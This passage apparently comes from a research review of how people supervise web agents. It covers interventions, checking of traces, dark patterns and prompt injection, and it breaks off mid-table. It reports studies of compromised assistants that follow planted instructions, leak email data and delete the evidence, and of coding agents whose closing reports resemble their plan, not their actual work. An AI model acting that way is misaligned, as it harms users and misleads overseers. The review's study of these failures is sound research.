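Kim and colleagues classify interventions by reason as well as form, and found that the structure of the task and the way the agent failed both affected how people intervened. Reason and form are likely to be connected, because a person has to stop an agent that is about to buy the wrong thing but can often just clear away something that is blocking the page. A study that records only pauses and takeovers would therefore tend to overrepresent serious problems and miss many small obstacles.

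This also casts some doubt on whether the "hands-off" group in CowCorpus was fully hands-off. Its members never took control, but they might have closed pop-ups or scrolled the page for the agent without the log recording it.

Implicit interventions are hard to identify, however. According to the CHI 2026 map's review of *Here, Let Me Help*, the researchers inferred them partly from mouse movements, which only hint at intent. A person who moves the pointer toward a button may be about to help, following the agent's work or fidgeting. The review also reports that participants were mostly new to web agents and connected with a university, and that the tasks covered six websites. More experienced users might step in earlier and tolerate less delay. The results are therefore best read as describing newcomers' use of one agent.

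### Why a raw count is a poor measure of distrust

A log can show that someone intervened without showing why. Suppose it records that Dana paused the agent, clicked the 10 am slot on the museum's calendar and let the agent continue. The agent may have picked the wrong time or been unable to operate the calendar. Dana may have wanted a morning visit all along without saying so, or she may have got tired of waiting. In all four cases, the log would record a one-step intervention followed by a handback. Only the wrong time would give her much reason to trust the agent less, and even then she might think it good enough for buying tickets.

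The user may also have changed her mind, which is an ordinary reason to interrupt an agent that has done nothing wrong. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, tests this with a simulated user who changes the goal or adds to it partway through a task. Because the interruptions are simulated, the benchmark can't show how often real people do this.

The most detailed figures on how often people step in for different reasons come from a design tool, not a browser. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 12 professional designers make web pages in Figma alongside an agent called CLEO, which could keep working while they edited the same page. The researchers identified six triggers for stepping in and calculated the share of the 255 turns in which each appeared, counting everything the agent did in response to one request as a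 turn.

| What prompted the designer to step in | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| The quality of the agent's work dropped | 15.3% |
| She thought of a new task for the agent | 15.3% |
| She wanted to see or use the result sooner | 14.5% |
| The agent took the request in a valid but unintended way | 10.6% |
| The work was ready for fine adjustments | 9.8% |
| The unfinished work gave her a new idea | 4.3% |

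Only the drop in quality is clearly a complaint about the agent. It makes up 22% of all triggers, counting each one once per turn. The unintended readings make up another 15%, though vague requests may have caused some of these. The rest came from the designer's own plans, ideas or hurry. Design is an extreme case, since people often discover what they want by looking at a draft. Someone buying museum tickets has less to discover, so errors probably cause a larger share of interventions in web errands. But even in CowCorpus, where people were mostly looking up facts, some found out what they wanted only by watching.

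Intervention counts can also mislead in the opposite direction, because distrust sometimes makes people intervene less, which would look like confidence in a log. In an earlier study with ten designers, Son and colleagues used a version of the agent that couldn't tell its own changes from the user's and sometimes reversed the user's edits. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent was working. Six of the ten also said they were reluctant to interrupt because of their experience with other agents, and feared that a change partway through would derail the work.

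In the later study, many designers who didn't yet know what the agent could do watched it closely from start to finish. Even when they saw a reason to step in, they held back to see how well it would manage. Others didn't intervene because their own work needed their full attention. The lack of interruptions therefore doesn't show that either group trusted the agent.

Trust can also affect how often people intervene by changing which tasks they give an agent. A person who distrusts an agent may give it only harmless tasks, such as looking up a price, and have no reason to interfere. Someone with more confidence may ask it to book a complicated trip and have to step in five times. Comparing only the number of interventions could therefore make the more trusting user seem less trusting.

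When one group of people intervenes more than another, the difference could come from their trust in the agent, or just as easily from the tasks, the websites, the agent's speed or how clearly people wrote their requests. Researchers can rule out some of these other causes by giving everyone the same tasks, but they would still need to know whether the agent was right each time someone stepped in, and why the person did it. A tool like CowPilot makes the agent's correctness easier to judge because it displays each step before taking it, so researchers could later check which rejected steps were correct. If someone keeps rejecting correct steps when she isn't in a hurry and doesn't prefer a different step, that would be fairly good evidence of distrust.

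Finding out why people step in takes more work than counting how often they do. Asking them at that moment would interrupt them again and might change what they do next. Son and colleagues waited a day, then showed the designers video clips and a timeline of their own session and asked what they had been doing and why. This took up to an hour per person, and people can misremember their motives or make them sound neater than they were, but their answers are still much more informative than the count alone.

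## Can people find the agent's mistakes by checking its record of the work?

People who didn't watch an agent work can look for mistakes afterwards in the trace, the agent's record of what it did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people do this in three studies built around Magentic-UI, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents. Participants failed to recognize almost half of the wrong answers when asked directly whether an answer was correct. A redesigned trace made participants faster and more confident but did not help them catch more errors.

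### Three live tasks at once

In the opening study, where people supervised three tasks at once, the researchers checked the results by hand and excluded attempts that ran out of time or failed for technical reasons.

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

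The table counts failures of the person and the agent together. We don't know how often the agent would have failed alone, so we can't tell how many errors people caught, but many got past them. In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read the log, which listed three items as added, and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

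In the aquarium task, the agent had to find the prices of daily tickets and annual passes, then compare their cost for two adults and two children, aged five and two, who visit four times a year. In six attempts it couldn't find the child's price, so it estimated one. The answer could then be wrong even if the arithmetic was correct. If the real ticket cost $30 and the agent guessed $25, its total for that child's four visits would be $20 too low.

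Noticing an error didn't ensure that participants got the right answer, even with all of Magentic-UI's controls available. Three of the six affected participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three arrived at the correct answer. The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent didn't handle either request successfully.

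Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed odd. This saves effort but can miss an estimated price, which looks just like a real one. Others had doubts but didn't pursue them. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official site and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Nine of the twelve complained that the trace was wordy, repetitive or hard to follow. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through 96 runs by other web agents and marked the steps a person would need to see to verify the answer. An average run had about twelve steps, but only three of them were needed. The rest included loading homepages, scrolling, and searches that found nothing useful.

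### Three ways to summarize a finished run

If the full trace is too long, the obvious remedy is a summary. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next had twelve people, eight of them from the opening study, judge finished runs with the help of three kinds:

- The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The Citation was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshots.
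- The Specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, with a tick beside each requirement that the agent had met, and then the assumptions the agent had made.

The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and followed the agent's own account even where it was false. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the researchers ticked that requirement. This was sensible, since software that summarized traces automatically might well repeat the agent's errors. Participants could also open the full trace. With each kind of summary, they judged two wrong answers and one right one.

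| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Review time, wrong answers | Review time, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 s | 320 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 s | 574 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 s | 492 s |

The ranking, with the Specification first and the Flowchart last, is uncertain because only three judgments separate each design from the next. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23.

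Each design also had its own tasks, which the researchers warn they had not balanced. One of the wrong answers shown with the Specification was that no gym within 200 meters of Tompkins Square Park, in Manhattan, offers a class before 7 am. Many people would doubt that without reading any summary. One of the Flowchart's wrong answers was a link to the wrong set of dog-genome files, which a layperson would have much less reason to doubt. The scoring also differed. Participants could answer that they had insufficient information, which the researchers accepted as correct for both of the Citation's wrong answers but for only one of the two in each other design.

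Before each review, participants estimated how long they would take to do the task themselves, and their average estimates were between seven and eight minutes. Reviews of the agent's work averaged six and a half minutes with the Flowchart or the Citation and almost nine with the Specification. The comparison slightly understates the time the agent saves, because thinking aloud slowed people down and the scale for estimates stopped at "10+". Still, with any of these designs, a person who checked every answer this thoroughly would save little time by delegating.

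On average, people liked the full trace least of the four displays, seemingly because they didn't want to read all the detail. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the full trace came first because of that detail.

### A faster check that caught no more errors

In the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface meant to offer both the detail and the overview. It kept the full trace and added the Specification's requirements and assumptions, each linked to highlighted passages and screenshots. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark that it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross that something contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain trace, and half of the answers were wrong. People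 could search the web freely, and a timer turned red after five minutes.

The agent in this study ran on GPT-5, whereas the summaries had covered runs by the weaker GPT-4o. Newer models have since overtaken both.

People took 271 seconds on average to catch an error with the plain trace and 230 with the new interface. The researchers report effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. Here the difference is 41 seconds and the standard deviation is roughly 62 seconds, so *g* is −0.65 after the correction.

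| Measure | Plain trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The small gain in accuracy amounts to 37 correct judgments out of 48 instead of 35. The paper doesn't list how many errors people caught, but its averages imply 13 out of 24 with either interface. The gain came from people accepting all the correct answers with the new interface, after wrongly rejecting two with the plain trace. So there is no sign that the new interface helped anyone detect an error, which was its main purpose.

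The change in confidence is more worrying. With the plain trace, people who accepted an answer were much less confident when it was wrong (3.64 on average) than when it was right (5.05), so some of them apparently sensed that they might have missed an error. With the new interface, that difference disappeared: average confidence was 4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for right ones. If that result holds up, people using the new interface would have less reason to recheck a wrong answer before paying.

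The study had only twelve participants, so its estimates are uncertain. The interval for time includes no effect, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it. Both calculations treat each judgment as if it came from a different person, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The design may still improve accuracy, since the interval for accuracy includes a large improvement. Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which the researchers think may have made the results of the two conditions more similar. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life, especially when little was at stake, so everyday users might catch fewer than 13 of 24 errors.

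### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

In the study of summaries, half of the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical" and concluded that the answer was correct.

An agent that searches the right websites in a sensible order is more likely to be right than one that searches haphazardly, but a sensible path is weak evidence because agents usually look sensible when they are wrong, too. Suppose an agent takes a sensible-looking path in 95% of the runs that end in a right answer and 80% of those that end in a wrong one. If half its answers are right, seeing a sensible path raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to only 54%. A person would learn much more by checking the one step that could have gone wrong, if she knew which one it was.

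Often the agent's mistake is an omission. One question in the final study asked which members of Apple's board had not held a top executive post at their companies when they joined. The agent named Susan Wagner but missed Wanda Austin and Ronald Sugar. A reviewer could confirm every fact about Wagner and never discover the other two. One participant said of this limitation, "We can only validate by the path they go through."

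Unstated assumptions are hard to see for the same reason. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that Magentic-UI consistently assumed the user was a Washington resident when it priced a Seattle children's museum, which shows all its prices on one page. But when it priced the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently assumed the user was a non-resident. The agent seems to have taken the easiest route through each site. An ordinary trace lists only the boxes the agent ticked, so a reader has to know the website to realize that it left one unticked.

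The new interface listed assumptions, which people found useful, but it also gave them new reasons to believe a wrong answer. One participant accepted an answer because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. Some of the green check marks in the interface were wrong, and the researchers suspect that the column of marks contributed to false confidence. People also tended to check what was easy to check. For instance, nine of the twelve participants checked calculations, which would not reveal a guessed ticket price.

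Some errors can be detected from the trace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of failed runs contained evidence, before the failure, that contradicted the error. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. This suggests that a sufficiently careful reader could have found evidence of the error in most failed runs, but would have had to look outside the trace in the other 28%. However, these figures concern what agents overlooked, and a clue that an analyst can find in a failed run may be much less obvious to someone who doesn't know that the run failed.

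This makes summarizing risky, because any summary short enough to read may drop the contradicting detail. The best figures on what agents leave out of their own summaries come from coding agents. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the agent's closing message with its log in thousands of real sessions. The message referred to about one action in eleven, and this share was no higher in sessions that later needed human correction. Summaries are meant to leave out most actions, so the low share isn't a fault in itself. It is more troubling that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its closing message tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. A person who reads such a message to check whether the agent followed its plan could wrongly conclude that it did.

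### What later studies of traces found

The most similar later test gave nearly the same result. Zhang and colleagues built an interface that picks out the few web pages an answer depends on and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place. For example, a user can see that the agent searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and correct the location there. They recruited 14 people through a university and compared the interface with a chat answer and source links. Both versions included the step-by-step trace. Half of the agent's eight answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the correct answer themselves, which is harder than judging whether the agent's answer is right.

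With the new interface, people who submitted a correct answer took 130 seconds on average instead of 168. Confidence across all tasks rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale. Overall accuracy was 82% compared with 75%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, 19 of 28 submissions (68%) were correct with the new interface, compared with 17 (61%). Zhang and colleagues also saw some people check that the agent had taken the expected actions, then accept the answer without examining whether those actions were right.

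In two small studies, better navigation saved time and raised confidence much more clearly than it improved accuracy. The studies used different interfaces, participants and agents, which makes this pattern more credible than either study could alone. Neither rules out a modest gain in accuracy, and helping people check equally well in less time would still be useful.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a better result for coding agents. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about ten recorded runs, using either the ordinary terminal log or a visual trace called VibeTrace, and they were faster and more accurate with VibeTrace. But the questions were about how a run had gone, where an error was, or what had caused it. A person deciding whether to trust an agent's answer has to work out whether there is an error at all, and the error may not appear in the trace. A clearer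 display could well help people answer the study's questions without helping them decide whether to trust an answer.

A study outside browsing suggests that tidier explanations can make errors harder to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in a language model's written solutions to math, logic and factual questions and showed them to 50 people in six formats. People picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time when the solution was a plain sequence of steps, but only 57.1% of the time when it began with a plan and then carried it out. They also saw more errors that weren't there in the plan format, yet slightly more people chose it as their overall favorite. Structure didn't always hurt, since people located 90.5% of errors in a format that split the problem into smaller ones. The wording and length also varied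 between formats, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the result is consistent with the Flowchart's poor results, and it is a good reason not to choose a display by asking people which they like.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study of data that AI had extracted from documents, likewise found that a model's explanations let people check quickly but made them less likely to detect errors.

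Showing people the case against an answer may help them reject wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with exam problems in math, physics and chemistry that were too hard for their participants to solve. Half of the model's answers were wrong, and each of five groups of about 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The published rates imply that people accepted 53% of the wrong answers with no explanation, 58% with an argument in favor, and 47% with arguments on both sides. These differences amount to a handful of judgments per group.

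In the same study, showing people the full reasoning trace raised their acceptance of right answers from 61% to 76%, but their acceptance of wrong ones only from 53% to 55%. These results are more favorable to reasoning traces than the paper's title suggests, and they don't fit well with Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right.

For an agent, the equivalent of a counterargument might be a list of the options it rejected. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a tree display for research agents, with branches for the directions an agent pursued, postponed and ruled out. The ordinary log contained the same information, but the 14 researchers who tried both often couldn't find it there, and all of them preferred the tree for understanding what the agent had decided. The study measured their impressions, not whether they caught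 more errors, and the previous experiments show that the two can differ widely. One participant did catch an error during a week of free use. They had gathered from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended data.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

All these error counts depend on someone deciding which answers are wrong, and this was difficult in the live tasks. The aquarium charged different prices on different days. Three participants noticed, and each wanted a total that the others would reject: one based on the average price, another on the highest, and another on weekends only.

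People also settled for less than they had asked for. One participant had requested every tuna appetizer on the recipe site, noticed that the agent had found five of the six, and called this "probably good enough". She may have decided that a sixth recipe wasn't worth another run, although judged by her literal request, the result was incomplete and she over-relied on the agent. Other participants changed the goal once they saw some results, for example by adding dishes after reading the menu or asking for a different output format.

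Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted the definition of a correct result whenever a participant changed the task, and accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had specified something else. This was lenient, so a stricter judge would have found more than the 16 errors they counted across the three tasks. For the study of summaries, they planned to score every answer as correct or incorrect, and realized only while running it that "insufficient" was sometimes a reasonable answer.

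In the final study, the researchers allowed only "yes" or "no" and compared people's replies with a fixed answer key. This made the results easier to compare but didn't remove the problem. The tasks came from a benchmark, and the researchers note that where several answers were reasonable, its answer key used whichever was easiest to obtain. For instance, the key's answer to a question about shipping prices assumes a non-residential address, because a residential one would require ticking another box. The key can therefore contain the same kind of convenient assumption as the agent's answer. Three participants disagreed with assumptions the agent had made. If a participant rejects an answer because it is wrong for her, her reply may be counted as a mistake.

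People trained to judge agents' work still don't fully agree. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), paid annotators practiced on ten example runs and then judged 106 runs by a small web agent, with at least two people on each. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.53 and 0.57 on whether the agent had achieved the user's goal, but only 0.36 to 0.45 on whether it had worked well. Many of the Microsoft participants relied on this second kind of judgment, about whether the agent's process was reasonable.

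The annotators then saw an automated checker's verdict and reasoning, and they changed 16.6% of their judgments about the outcome, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues interpret these as failures that the annotators had missed at first. Many probably were, but some annotators may have deferred to the checker or adopted its stricter standard.

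## Does supervision protect people on manipulative or hostile web pages?

Agents make many mistakes on honest websites, and some websites try to cause mistakes because their owners or an attacker can profit from them. A dark pattern is an interface designed to push users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box consenting to advertising. A prompt injection is text planted in a page or file that the agent treats as an instruction. In the main experiment on dark patterns, people avoided more of them when supervising an agent than when working alone, although much of the improvement came from the agent. The evidence on prompt injections is less direct and more discouraging.

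### People working alone and people supervising Operator

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock websites for *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, modelled on services such as Amazon, Instagram and YouTube. Each site contained one dark pattern. They first ran six agents on the sites without supervision. Four were general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that controlled a browser through an open-source framework. The other two were commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, whose makers had trained them to pause before sensitive actions.

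No agent explicitly recognized more than six of the 16 dark patterns, and recognizing one didn't always help an agent avoid it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted that the advertising box was already ticked but left it that way. Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the patterns and stopping to ask the user what to do at the other five.

The researchers then recruited 22 people through social media and word of mouth. Each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight, and the researchers varied which tasks and which condition came first. For the supervised tasks, participants watched recordings of Operator at work, which they could pause. They approved what the agent was doing by letting the video play on, or objected by skipping the task.

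| What the website did | Avoided it alone | Avoided it supervising | Operator without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added an extra product to the cart | 70.0% | 100.0% | Avoided it |
| Disguised an ad as a search result | 70.0% | 91.7% | Avoided it |
| Claimed that a product was popular | 100.0% | 90.9% | Avoided it |
| Ticked an advertising box in advance (bad default) | 33.3% | 80.0% | Asked the user |
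| Worded a consent box confusingly (trick question) | 45.5% | 81.8% | Asked the user |
| Made data sharing a condition of subscribing | 25.0% | 50.0% | Asked the user |
| Buried a data-sharing clause in long terms | 20.0% | 33.3% | Asked the user |
| Demanded an account before a comment (forced registration) | 40.0% | 25.0% | Asked the user |

Tang and colleagues write that participants were less likely to fall for dark patterns under supervision in 14 of the 16 tasks. Their figures show improvement in ten tasks, no difference in four and a decline in two. The 14 seems to include the four ties, where every participant avoided the dark pattern both with and without supervision.

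Each percentage comes from ten to twelve people, so single rows don't mean much. The decline for forced registration is from four people in ten to three in twelve, and the decline for popularity claims is one person. The totals, calculated from the percentages, are more informative. People avoided the pattern in 127 of 176 tasks when working alone (72%) and in 148 of 176 when supervising (84%).

### How much of the improvement came from the agent?

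In 11 of the 16 tasks, Operator had avoided the dark pattern without any help. If the recordings showed the same behavior, participants supervising those tasks could succeed by doing nothing. They succeeded 119 times out of 121, compared with 109 when working alone. These ten extra successes, out of 21 across all the tasks, are hard to attribute to good supervision. At least one of the two failures may have come from supervising too actively, since the researchers describe a participant who disagreed with the agent's choice and then relied on a popularity claim.

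The five tasks in which Operator asked the user are a better test, because the outcome depended on the person's answer. People avoided the pattern 29 times out of 55 when supervising and 18 times out of 55 when doing the tasks alone. That is a substantial improvement, but supervisors still went along with the pattern nearly half the time, even after Operator had stopped to ask them.

Tang and colleagues chose Operator because supervision of a weak agent would have looked useful merely for catching obvious blunders. The choice makes sense for comparing people alone with people using an agent, but it leaves out the case that worries most people, a careless agent that ticks the wrong box without asking. All four general-purpose models accepted the advertising box, but nobody supervised them, so we don't know how many participants would have stopped one.

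It is also unclear whether newer agents need this help less. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, found that larger models served their users more faithfully on manipulative platforms, but it cites an earlier benchmark, DECEPTICON, in which larger models were more susceptible to manipulation.

### Avoiding a trick without noticing it

After each task, the researchers defined deceptive design and asked participants whether they had seen any. Participants said no after 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of tasks done alone. When supervising, people avoided more dark patterns but reported seeing them slightly less often.

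One reason is that participants often ended a task at the first surprise, whether or not it was related to the dark pattern. For example, some objected when Operator accepted the terms and conditions without scrolling through them. A person who stops there avoids the data-sharing clause near the bottom without learning that it exists. Participants otherwise tended to accept what the agent did.

The other reason is that participants looked mainly where the agent looked, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunneling. Four participants said they had focused only on the product the agent selected, and two others checked only the tab it had opened. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another approved a pack of trash bags, then returned to the site and realized the bags might be too small.

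The screen probably made this worse. It showed the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other, and eight participants described switching back and forth between them, often missing actions because the display changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Working out whether it picked a product because it was cheapest, for example, would have left them less time to read the page.

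However, narrow attention is sometimes harmless. If the agent picks a pack of staples that has no false "only 2 left" label, the supervisor loses nothing by missing that label on another pack. Some of the drop in awareness may mean that the agent kept people away from the manipulation. Missing part of the page matters more when that part contains a better product or the terms of the purchase. The difference of seven percentage points also amounts to only about a dozen answers from 22 people, so it could be chance.

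Participants in both conditions were probably more alert than ordinary users. The researchers didn't tell them beforehand what the study was about, but anyone who has just answered a question about deceptive design will probably expect to see it on the next website.

### Should ending the task count as success?

Tang and colleagues argue that it should, because people often abandon frustrating websites, which protects them. In three of the tasks, participants could succeed only by skipping the task to avoid forced registration, the data-sharing condition or the clause hidden in the terms.

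Counting a decision to continue as a failure is easiest to defend when continuing would cause a harm that the person cares about and can't undo. It is harder to defend for forced registration, where the task was to comment under a video and the site blocked comments until the user created an account. One participant explained that "some websites require you to create login credentials in order to post", which was true of this one. Giving an email address in order to comment may be a reasonable trade, but the study counts it as a failure.

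Ending the task also meant different things in the two conditions. A person working alone could untick the advertising box and still subscribe, but a supervisor watching a recording could object only by skipping. The rise from 33% to 80% is therefore a difference between people who fixed a setting and people who refused to go on. In a live system like Magentic-UI, the supervisors could have paused the agent, unticked the box and handed control back.

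The study also didn't include a version of the websites without a dark pattern, so we can't tell whether supervisors were good at sensing manipulation or just quick to stop the agent. If Dana skips every errand in which the agent accepts a website's terms, she will avoid all the bad terms but won't get her museum tickets. Participants lost nothing by skipping errands because the subscriptions and purchases weren't real.

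If Dana stops the agent and buys the tickets herself, she is back in the condition in which eight of twelve people left the advertising box ticked. She will do better than they did if she stopped the agent because she saw the box, but she may not if she stopped it because it was scrolling too fast.

Tang and colleagues propose testing agents with a completion rate that excludes runs in which the website manipulated the agent. The same measure would work for evaluating supervisors. Dana would get credit for tickets bought on the terms she wanted, and researchers could count abandoned errands separately. Adding honest websites to the tests would show how often people stop an agent that has done nothing wrong.

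In an earlier experiment, *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 39 people did tasks on altered copies of real websites, such as airline and health sites. Participants could move on only by completing each task, and all of them completed every one. For one task, the researchers put malicious instructions and a false justification for collecting sensitive data into a privacy policy, and 38 of the 39 people accepted the policy.

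People and agents also had somewhat different weaknesses. When a site used emotional language to sell a paid membership, about two thirds of the people switched it on, while the agents almost never did. When the site had switched the membership on in advance, most agents left it on. It is unclear how often people did the same, because the paper gives their failure rate as 36% in the text and 77% in a table. If 36% is right, a person and an agent could catch each other's mistakes fairly well, but if 77% is right, they would often make the same one.

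Chen, Ma and colleagues conclude that human supervision alone can't guarantee safety. That may be true, but nobody in their experiment supervised an agent. The results show that people miss these tricks when doing the work themselves. A supervisor with nothing else to do might be more careful, or might pay less attention because the agent seems to be doing the work well.

### Private information in a message the agent wrote

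An agent can also cause harm on a legitimate website by revealing too much private information. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested whether people notice such disclosures in messages written for them. The study covers emails and posts instead of browsing, but reviewing them is similar to approving a form before an agent submits it.

The researchers surveyed 300 people in the United States, with 50 in each of six scenarios. In one scenario, participants had to answer a message from their mother asking about work, and their notes included confidential company information. Each participant wrote a reply, then read an agent's reply and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or thought both were good. The researchers had picked agent replies that revealed every sensitive item, and they did not mention privacy until participants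 had chosen. They then pointed out the sensitive items and asked how harmful it would be to reveal each one.

This lets the study measure disclosure by each participant's own view of what is harmful. If a participant rated two items as harmful and the message contained one of them, the disclosure rate for that message was 50%. The average was 15.7% for the messages people wrote themselves. For the messages they chose, it was 38.4% if only a clear preference for the agent's version counts as choosing it, and 55.0% if "both are good" also counts, on the grounds that an agent would send its own version unless the user objected.

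The last two figures look too high. By the researchers' definition, someone who rates nothing as harmful discloses nothing harmful. They report that 181 of the 300 chosen messages contained something the participant considered harmful, but based on their description of the participants, at most 149 could have. The most likely explanation is that the total includes 58 people who liked the agent's message and saw no harm in any of it. Without them, the rates would be roughly 29% and 36%. The main finding still holds, because those rates are about twice the rate in people's own messages.

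Only 28.3% of participants rejected the agent's message and mentioned privacy as a reason. Another 20% preferred their own message mainly because of its tone or personality. Many of these people later agreed that the agent's version contained something harmful, but they had avoided it by luck, like the supervisors who stopped Operator for an unrelated reason. They could start accepting harmful messages once agents learn to imitate a user's style.

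The people who missed the disclosures often praised the message for being detailed, but in these scenarios the extra details that made it look helpful included the private information.

Real users might do better than participants, because they could delete a sentence instead of having to choose between whole messages. They might also do worse, because participants had just written a more discreet version of their own and real users wouldn't have. The harm ratings may be somewhat inflated, since people tend to find more harm in a disclosure after a researcher has drawn attention to it. The agents ran on models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models may reveal less, but that wouldn't make people better at spotting the disclosures that remain.

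### Do people notice when an agent follows planted instructions?

Few researchers have tested whether supervising a browser agent protects people on manipulative or hostile web pages. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how 48 people handled an agent's problematic actions in a live web environment, but mainly to compare ways of arranging supervision. The largest test of whether people notice a compromised agent used chat assistants that could read files, search the web or handle email.

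In that test, Li, Dai and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2026) had 303 people each do three everyday or professional tasks with an AI assistant, such as choosing the best job applicant or answering emails. An attack had compromised the assistant in every task. Most of the attacks hid instructions in something the assistant read, such as a note in an applicant's CV that could bias the ranking. The others worked through the assistant's memory or tools. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

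| Warning shown | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the user at a suspicious reply | 25.0% |

These rates are high estimates because they include people who answered "unsure". Only 2.7% of those given the notice at the start correctly described what had gone wrong. The alert did help, but it appeared at the suspicious reply and users had to acknowledge it. Even so, three quarters of them reported nothing.

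The exact figures are uncertain. The paper's text describes three groups of about 100 people, but its tables give groups of 183, 60 and 60. The paper also reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack, about twice the overall rate its tables imply. The lower rates in the tables may be shares of tasks instead of people. Even so, most people did not notice an attack in any of three compromised tasks.

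Alerts seem to have helped more when people could easily check the reply. In the web search task, the share who noticed something rose from 9.8% with the initial notice to 50% with the alert. In the email task, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%, because the assistant leaked information and then deleted the evidence, which left people little to check.

Participants who saw the stronger warnings and still missed the attack often said they trusted the assistant more afterwards. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' redesigned trace likewise made people more confident in wrong answers.

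Browser agents are also hard to supervise because the supervisor and the agent may not be reading the same text. According to a University of Washington article on agent security, planted text may sit in a page's code, where the agent can read it but a person looking at the screen can't. The supervisor can only notice what the agent does next. Someone whose agent is buying a museum ticket might notice it opening an unrelated website, but would have little reason to suspect an attack if it stayed on the museum's site and picked a more expensive ticket.

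Confirmation prompts offer limited protection against hostile pages if the agent decides when to ask. In Microsoft's computer-use product, the agent refers a task to a human supervisor when it needs confirmation or more information. An agent that treats an attacker's text as its user's instructions may not ask. Fixed rules, such as always asking before a payment, avoid this problem, though the person still has to recognize that the payment is wrong. Microsoft also advises customers to run these agents in trusted, isolated environments, which limits the damage even if nobody notices the attack.

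## Is it better to approve every step, approve a plan, or be asked only about risky actions?

Designers can have an agent ask for approval before every step, once for a whole plan, or only before actions that look risky. The studies so far favor approving a plan, followed by a few well-chosen prompts, though the case against constant approval is weaker for short errands than people often assume. Under every arrangement, people approve many actions they never requested.

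### Two dimensions and one errand

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, in which 48 people supervised a computer-use agent on the live web. They compared four oversight strategies, or fixed rules for who decides what and when, along two dimensions. Delegation structure is how the person and the agent divide the work, such as whether the person hands over single actions or a whole plan. Engagement level is how much the person takes part while the agent works.

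Suppose Dana has asked for museum tickets for Saturday, the agent clicks Sunday by mistake, and the checkout page has a pre-ticked box that adds a $10 donation. The four arrangements below are simplified examples of where a strategy can sit on the two dimensions, not the exact interfaces that Chen and colleagues tested.

| Arrangement | When the agent asks Dana | Where a prompt could reveal the wrong day | Where a prompt could reveal the donation |
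|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | Before each click | At the calendar | At the payment |
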